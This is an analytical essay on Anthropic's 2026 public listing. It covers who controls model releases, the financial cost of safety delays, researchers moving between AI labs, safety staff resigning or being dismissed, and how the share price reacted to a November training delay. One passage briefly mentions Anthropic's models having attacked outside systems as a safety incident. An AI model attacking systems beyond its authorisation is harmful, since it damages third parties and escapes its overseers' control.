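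Later changes to the filing were mostly to the price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, set the offering at 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and kept the description of who controls the company almost word for word. The registration took effect the next day, and trading began on 19 November. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a price above that range.

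| | Shares | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering before the banks' option | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares the banks chose to buy | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven business partners | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

According to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026), the partners included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom. They bought non-voting shares.

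### Who can stop a release

Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of shares and sold only one to the public. The other classes mostly exist to distribute votes or to keep them from business partners. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

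| Who | Power over a release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Red Team | Reviews each model's cyber abilities | Others make the decision |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate | The board can replace the chief executive |
| Board of directors | Oversees both of them, and must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too | Most of its members depend on the Trust for their seats |
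| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, and must approve the same kind of Risk Report | No authority over daily management or strategy |
| Seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of general votes | Cannot choose the Trust's directors |
| Employees, through Class E shares | Votes on a few matters | Need the founders as allies |
| Public shareholders | One vote a share, and some rights to sue | Always outvoted if the founders agree |

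Two weeks before a launch, the red team might find that the new model can break into well-defended networks, and the safety staff might ask for 90 more days even though customers have already planned around the launch date. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to judge whether the risk assessment was adequate. If both wanted to wait, nobody could easily make them launch, even if shareholders were furious, because the founders hold a majority of the general votes and the Trust picks most of the board.

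It is much harder for anyone to make them wait. The two men who decide are both co-founders, so they also belong to the group that controls the shareholder vote. Sharma thinks investors should ask how the company would settle a disagreement between them. If both wanted to launch, the Trust's directors, who are supposed to hold four of the board's seven seats, could try to stop them by voting as a bloc. But one of those four seats was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The remaining six directors could have split three against three, and under the charter at that time the chief executive would have broken the tie.

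*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the Trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that Anthropic denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. These accounts differ less than they seem to. The trustees can refuse to approve the one kind of Risk Report that needs their consent, but otherwise they can only advise, or replace directors and wait for the new ones to act, which might take longer than the two weeks before the launch.

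Mowshowitz also found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, staff who sided with the founders against the Trust could get a similar result by voting. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. He described the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and Anthropic's appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, fits that description. Bernanke may still know a good deal about resisting pressure, since he led the Fed through a financial crisis.

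Public shareholders have the weakest position. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, excluding the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own, for a year and until the case ends. Anthropic had roughly 18 billion shares, based on figures from its first day of trading, when it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. If three-quarters of them carry votes, 10% would be about 1.35 billion shares. That is more than Anthropic sold in the public offering, and would cost about $112 billion at the offer price. Nobody who first bought in the offering could qualify before November 2027.

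Investors can more easily sue over the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over whether its directors balanced the required interests. Directors normally win such cases if they informed themselves, had no personal stake and made a decision that a sensible person could have made. People who own no shares cannot sue on this ground, even if a dangerous release harms them.

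### A 90-day delay in dollars

Sharma proposes that, before the board approves any launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay to find out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic's published figures allow a rough version. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. If it would have risen by the same amount in the fourth quarter, and the delay lasted the whole quarter, Anthropic would lose growth and perhaps some customers, but it would still sell its existing models. Its computing bills would not change.

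| Effect of the delay on sales | Revenue lost | Share of the $131 billion Anthropic held in October |
|---|---|---|
| Growth halves | $2.7 billion | 2% |
| Growth stops | $5.4 billion | 4% |
| Growth stops and a fifth of existing sales go to rivals | $8.8 billion | 7% |

Anthropic could afford any of these. The offering and private sale have since added about $118 billion before fees, so it has less reason than ever to say it lacks the money to wait.

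Anthropic's contracts are a bigger worry. By the November amendment it had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. Spread evenly, that would be $11 billion a quarter, or about two-thirds of its third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If a delay made Anthropic miss such a target, it could put at risk more than three times the revenue lost in the worst case above. Anthropic's 2023 policy had promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. These contracts make a pause harder to afford, though they also buy the computers that safety research needs.

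A 90-day test is also fairly mild. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If it would otherwise keep growing at that rate for a year, a year-long pause that held it at $17 billion a quarter would cost the company about $126 billion in revenue, close to everything it held in October. That is an upper estimate, because growth that fast is unlikely to last, but it suggests why a company that could easily absorb a three-month delay would resist promising to wait for as long as safety required.

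### Whether the filing binds anyone

Sceptics can cite nearly every sentence about releases as evidence that the S-1 protects Anthropic from its shareholders and promises the public nothing. Anthropic decides case by case and may delay a model if it sees fit. It can also rewrite its scaling policy, and in February it removed that policy's general promise to pause. Mowshowitz objected on his blog, thezvi, that the rewritten policy contains no gate that a model must pass before deployment, and the case-by-case wording in the S-1 does not add one. The risk factors also warn investors that the company's safeguards may fail.

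Listing exposes some changes of course to more scrutiny and legal risk. When loops described the company's structure on 7 October, the trust agreement was secret, and outsiders could only guess how shareholders might dissolve the Trust. Anthropic published the agreement less than three weeks later. Listed companies also have to report changes to their charters within four business days. If the founders and employees overrule the Trust, investors and journalists will learn of it almost at once, and Anthropic will have to explain itself under the same laws on misleading statements. By contrast, it can revise its scaling policy by posting a new version on its website.

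The disclosures also give some legal cover to managers who want to hold a model back, though they put no pressure on managers who don't. Anthropic told buyers that its safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth, and that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders who lose money because of a delay will therefore find it hard to claim that they weren't warned. The S-1 also covers Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data, which the company has presented as a safety measure and which Mowshowitz counts among the problems that hurt Fable in the third quarter.

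The founders' share and the Trust seem to protect a cautious chief executive from impatient shareholders, which matters a great deal at a company valued at $2 trillion. They do much less to restrain a chief executive who has stopped being cautious, especially if the other founders agree with him. They therefore don't solve Patell and Guest's type shift problem, in which the person who made a promise changes. On the first day of trading, Amodei said that neither commercial nor political pressure would determine how fast Anthropic builds AI, EconoTimes reported. The filing shows that he has the power to keep that promise, but investors have to rely on his word that he will.

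### What other developers tell their investors

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that as many as three American companies might list in 2026 at valuations above $1 trillion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed first and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News. Its investors were also buying into rockets and satellites, so xAI's release decisions mattered less to the price they paid.

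Older technology companies have also warned investors about AI. Microsoft told shareholders in 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and Alphabet warned a few months later that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems that might damage its brands. Both companies treated AI as a risk to their reputations. They have had much more to warn about since, but the law requires them to disclose only what matters to investors. Alphabet had more than $100 billion of revenue in a single quarter of 2025, so delaying one model might not change its results enough to mention, even if a similar delay would have a major effect on Anthropic's.

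OpenAI has ruled out a listing in 2026, so outsiders have no OpenAI S-1 to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI used to tell investors on its website that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. That was blunter than anything in Anthropic's risk factors. By April 2026 it was sending investors a note about its advantage in computing power over Anthropic. Fraud laws also cover private share sales, but the public sees such notes only when someone leaks them.

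OpenAI has a formal check on releases that Anthropic lacks. When it reorganised its business in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms under which a safety committee of the controlling non-profit can require changes to a model or halt its release. On safety questions, the directors of the business are supposed to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh the two against each other. A state official can also take OpenAI to court over its terms. Outside Anthropic, only shareholders with about a hundred billion dollars' worth of votes have comparable power over its Trust. But OpenAI has not yet had to tell public investors, under threat of liability, how often its safety committee has used these powers.

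## How recruits and investors responded, 2019 to 2026

Anthropic's shares have had a market price since 19 November 2026, so outsiders can now see how investors react on the day the company announces a decision about a model. Recruits have been reacting for much longer, by changing employers. *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company by 虎嗅网, reports that a dozen or so OpenAI employees followed Anthropic's founders within weeks of the company's creation. They had worked with the founders, so their move is weak evidence of how strangers respond to a laboratory's public statements. Outsiders need data on many moves to judge that response.

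### Moves between laboratories

In May 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published data on engineers' moves between AI labs, drawn from a platform that tracks more than 650 million professionals (SignalFire, 2025). Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (Fortune, 2025).

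*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results of a study by the British firm Zeki Data. The firm followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026.

| Laboratory | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki, 2025) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
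|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | Not given |

A fast-growing laboratory will look attractive in the third column whatever its staff think of it, because many people join for each one who leaves. If a tenth of each laboratory's starting staff left every year, these growth rates alone would produce about 16 arrivals per departure at Anthropic, 11 at OpenAI and 4 at Google DeepMind. The actual figures imply that about 7% of Anthropic's starting staff and 21% of OpenAI's left in a year, so growth does not explain the whole difference. This estimate is rough because it combines average growth since 2022 with departures in 2025, and because people seldom leave in their first year, when they are usually still waiting for their first shares.

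Company size also affects the 8 to 1 figure. If OpenAI had 2,000 engineers and Anthropic 500, and each hired 500 more, four people would move to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, even if nobody preferred either company. The Chinese profile lists 44 moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and 9 in the opposite direction, about 5 to 1, but gives no source or time period.

Engineers do seem to have preferred Anthropic, though by a smaller margin than the headlines suggested, and it is unclear from the numbers whether its caution was the reason. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures from the lab, including large cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race, and the prospect of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

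### Meta's offers in 2025

In July 2025 Meta began hiring for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The offers were close to an experiment on why researchers stay at a laboratory, since anyone who turned down that much to stay presumably valued something about it.

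Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. In a podcast interview that OODA Loop reported on, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that his employees were staying anyway. According to the Chinese profile, Anthropic lost two people to Meta. If that is right, it is impressive, and Amodei took a risk by not paying more.

Staying at Anthropic was also a good investment. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, so someone who kept $5 million of shares would have had about $26 million eight months later, ignoring dilution. At the public offering price, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees other than the founders had more than $100 million each, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they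 turned* (Fore, 2026). Nobody could be sure of this in July 2025, but an engineer who expected it could have refused Meta without caring about safety.

### How to put a price on a reputation

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists would accept lower pay from companies that let them publish. He studied biologists who held several job offers at once and compared the offers made to the same person. Comparing salaries across companies would not have answered the question, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

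In a hypothetical case, a strong researcher is offered $900,000 by a laboratory that allows publication and $1.2 million by one that does not. A weaker researcher is offered only $600,000, by the secretive laboratory. The average offer is $900,000 at both laboratories, so researchers seem to give up no pay to publish. But the strong researcher, the only one with both offers, would give up 25% to publish. Stern found a discount of about that size.

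The same method could price a reputation for safety. A survey would collect every offer that each candidate held and estimate

ln(pay) = a + b × S + c × X,

where a is a separate constant for each candidate, which captures ability, S is 1 if the laboratory has a reputation for care and 0 if not, and X stands for other features of the job, such as computing power and permission to publish. If candidates accept 25% less to work at a careful laboratory, b is about −0.29.

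Two problems make it harder to estimate what recruits will give up for a preferred employer at AI laboratories than at the employers Stern studied. Much of the pay comes in shares, so a candidate who expects Anthropic to grow will accept fewer of them, and that optimism will be wrongly counted as a preference for safety. There are also only a few laboratories, and Anthropic differs from the others in many ways besides its reputation for care. A survey could avoid the second problem by comparing offers before and after 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. If recruits had valued the promise, the company should have had to pay more afterwards.

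The share sale partly solves the first problem by giving Anthropic's shares a public price. It also weakens the rival explanation that recruits join to get rich, since new recruits cannot expect the gains early employees made.

### DeepMind's stricter publication rules

Google DeepMind signalled that its researchers would have less freedom to publish, something the scientists in Stern's study were willing to accept lower pay for. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting from them. The new process made it harder to publish work that might reveal weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing research.

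In 2016 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever defended openness partly "for recruitment purposes", so a laboratory that becomes less open should find recruiting harder. According to Zeki, DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, a decline that Zeki's founder linked to the publication rules. Worldwide, DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Thirteen of the 29 people credited as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left.

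The timing and the destinations both suggest that publication was not the main cause. The earlier figure for the arrivals ratio dates from two years before the new rules, and DeepMind was reorganising around its Gemini models for much of the period in between. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory "were asked to build products for Google". In the year to August 2026, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic has generally declined to publish research on making models more capable since 2023, so it would have been a poor choice for researchers who left mainly to publish such work.

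The rules may have mattered more to people who wanted to run their own research. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence. Zeki's founder said research-minded staff were increasingly starting companies and taking friends with them.

### The reasons recruits give to rivals

Amodei believes that recruits can change the laboratories they reject. He wrote in November that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few had done so, he said, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Fore reports that Amodei described the same thing in 2024 at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, saying that after about five such messages the other company "gets really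 sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same work.

Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It is plausible for measures a company can copy by hiring a team, and a rival that has just lost a candidate has reason to listen. Mowshowitz liked the idea but worried that candidates who wanted to fit in at Anthropic would cite practices it values, and that rivals would overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

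The chief executive's request could make recruits' explanations less informative to rivals. Suppose 90% of recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety testing would say so, and 30% of those who chose it for other reasons would say the same. A rival that hears one such explanation should triple its odds that testing mattered to that recruit. If the request raises the 30% to 90%, the rival should learn nothing from these explanations about whether testing mattered, however many recruits write to it.

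Amodei's plan might work even if recruits don't care about a practice, because a rival will copy it if it believes they do. But a rival trying to impress recruits has reason to copy whatever they can see, such as a published policy or a team with "safety" in its name, and recruits see little of how either works in practice. Rivals matched Anthropic's published frameworks much sooner than its strict safeguards on biology.

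### Insiders who left, and three whom OpenAI dismissed

Employees know things that recruits do not, so a resignation can be more informative than a policy. Resigning is also costly if it means giving up unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised that team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His complaint was more useful to recruits than a general expression of worry because it concerned a specific public promise and he could know whether OpenAI was keeping it. He joined Anthropic the same month, so he gave up less by leaving,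 but the move also showed where he thought he could do the work.

Outsiders could infer less from former employees' silence than it seemed. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to agree not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, believing it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Very few safety signals in this field have involved such a large expected loss for an individual. OpenAI then abandoned the practice, and Altman said he was embarrassed by it.

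Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, but resigned on 8 September that year and left the industry. He had spent three years researching pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he told *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

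Some people suspected a stunt before the share sale, and Coxon denied it in advance. The company had little reason to stage one, since its bankers would hardly have wanted the story weeks before they approached investors. Coxon had no obvious reason to help either. He had joined that year, so he had probably received few or none of his shares, and he did not move to a competitor. His resignation is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right, because his central claim was a forecast and he did not point to a broken promise.

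Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him the next day and kept his job. Hubinger wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the decade, though he judged the risk from current models to be low. A recruit could infer that Anthropic tolerates blunt criticism from senior staff, even at an awkward moment. Anthropic did not say whether it agreed with Hubinger.

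Dissent also spread in a more organised form. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Signing probably took little courage, since OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic signed too, but it let staff see how many colleagues at other companies shared their concern. By November some former allies had turned against Anthropic. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and on the day of the company's market debut Coxon addressed more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

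OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

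Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the investigation, because a careless laboratory that punished critics would give the same explanation as a careful one that punished employees for leaking secrets. Since October, recruits have had less reason to be reassured by the silence of OpenAI's safety staff, because some of them may be afraid to speak. Five weeks later, OpenAI admitted METR as one of its embedded evaluators, which gave outsiders another source of information on the company, though OpenAI set the rules of access.

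### How share prices react to releases

Investors' reactions are easier to measure than recruits' motives, at least for listed companies. Economists use an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return they would otherwise have expected:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly the share moves with the market, both estimated from earlier trading. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the effect of the event, provided that nothing else important happened on those days.

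*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and 36 releases by other companies. It sorted companies by how closely their shares had followed AI over the previous 13 weeks, then measured how much the most exposed shares outperformed the least exposed after adjusting for the market.

| Days around the release | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
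|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Day of release to day after | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Day of release to five days after | 1.2% | 0.7% |

In the first two windows, investors reacted roughly three to four times as strongly to frontier models as to other models, which suggests that they distinguish important releases from minor ones. About a third of the three-day gain came on the day before the release, perhaps because news had leaked. The averages measure how investors respond to a more capable model, and a company's caution hardly affects them.

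Investors may also respond to whether a laboratory publishes its models' weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term US government bond yields, which reflect expectations about growth and interest rates, moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive shifted by similar amounts after both. Open models were usually further behind the frontier, and many releases came close together, so the study had to separate overlapping effects statistically.

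A third study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), looked at market reactions to news about AI agents, starting with an Anthropic announcement on 27 January 2026. It found the clearest reaction around 24 February, when prices fell most for companies whose revenue AI threatened directly. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause on 24 February, but the shared date is misleading because investors selling those shares were worried about competition from AI. Even the link to AI agents is tentative, since trading roughly doubled among the threatened service companies and rose almost as much in the comparison group.

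Safety incidents are harder to study through share prices, because OpenAI has no listed shares and Anthropic had none when its models attacked outside systems. An incident at Google or Meta affects only a small part of a very large business. Nvidia's shares fell so sharply after DeepSeek released R1 that the effect was clear without a statistical test, but investors were reacting to a cheap, capable model rather than a safety incident.

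### What investors and customers made of the September calls

Investors were already deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Those Reuters interviewed a week later talked mostly about competition and profits. They expected the leading laboratories to keep overtaking one another, The Straits Times reported. Inside Anthropic, staff were debating how to balance spending on new models against profitability.

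According to the Chinese profile, some people close to the listing argued that the safety debate had strengthened the case for going public, because a listed company would face stricter disclosure and outside supervision. People who stand to gain from a listing would be likely to make this argument, but Anthropic's October filing did reveal more than its earlier policies had.

Business customers had less reason to welcome a slowdown. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the pledges had unsettled startups that buy from the two laboratories. A startup that designs a product around next year's model presumably suffers if that model arrives late. Hornstein thought the effect on the companies' share offerings was unclear. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was looking to buy less regardless of the essay, because it was developing its own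 models.

If customers penalise a slowdown and investors don't, a laboratory that slows down loses sales first and may later raise capital more cheaply. Nobody has published figures for how many startups switched suppliers.

### Why valuations say little

Anthropic's valuation rose throughout this period, but its revenue grew so fast that the rise doesn't show whether investors reward caution. Annualised revenue went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026, an average increase of a little under 1% a day. If the company's value rose in proportion, a reputation for safety worth 5% of the valuation would equal about five days of growth. Nobody knows the right valuation that precisely, so nobody can tell whether the reputation is worth 5% or nothing. The value of the Mythos warning can't be worked out for the same reason.

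Anthropic's share price after its listing was no easier to interpret. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the shares quickly lost more than a tenth of their opening price on the first day and settled at around $97, and pointed to investors' wariness of debt and spending on data centres. By the following week the shares were below the offer price of $83.

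### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen security around its weights and improve alignment. The company could wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. The delay applied to training, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) stated, although headlines described a pause on a release. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build the next, although Amodei wanted a law requiring perhaps 60 to 90 days.

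He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The transfer is harder to copy than the delay, because a laboratory short of computing power might have had to wait six weeks anyway but would still want its best engineers working on the next model.

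Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open and closed up 15.86%, at $106.45, after the newly listed company announced that it would slow AI development. The rise added about $190 billion to its market value. The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reported the view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company, but also mentioned bargain hunting after the price fell below $83 the week before.

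Investors had other reasons to buy that day. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which was impressive evidence of its models' abilities. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%, and Alphabet's rose 7.4%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) noted that Anthropic's shares had also gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before Amodei's announcement.

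An event study would be unreliable here. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, so if Anthropic's shares usually moved twice as much as the market, their abnormal return was about 13%. But estimating that ratio, β, normally takes months of prices, and the shares had traded for six days. If they typically moved 8% a day independently of the market, a 13% abnormal return is only about 1.6 times the usual movement, and economists generally want at least twice.

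If only 2% of the $190 billion came from the delay, that would be $3.8 billion. The company would lose about $2.5 billion of revenue if sales would otherwise have kept growing at the third quarter's pace and six weeks without a new model stopped that growth entirely. A less careful laboratory would gladly copy a delay that investors reward so generously. Investors may already have assumed that the company would take such precautions, or they may have read the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model will be.

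They will have another chance to react in January, when Anthropic has to begin training or extend the delay. By then its shares will have traded for about a month longer, and a second delay would be harder to mistake for a matter of convenient scheduling.
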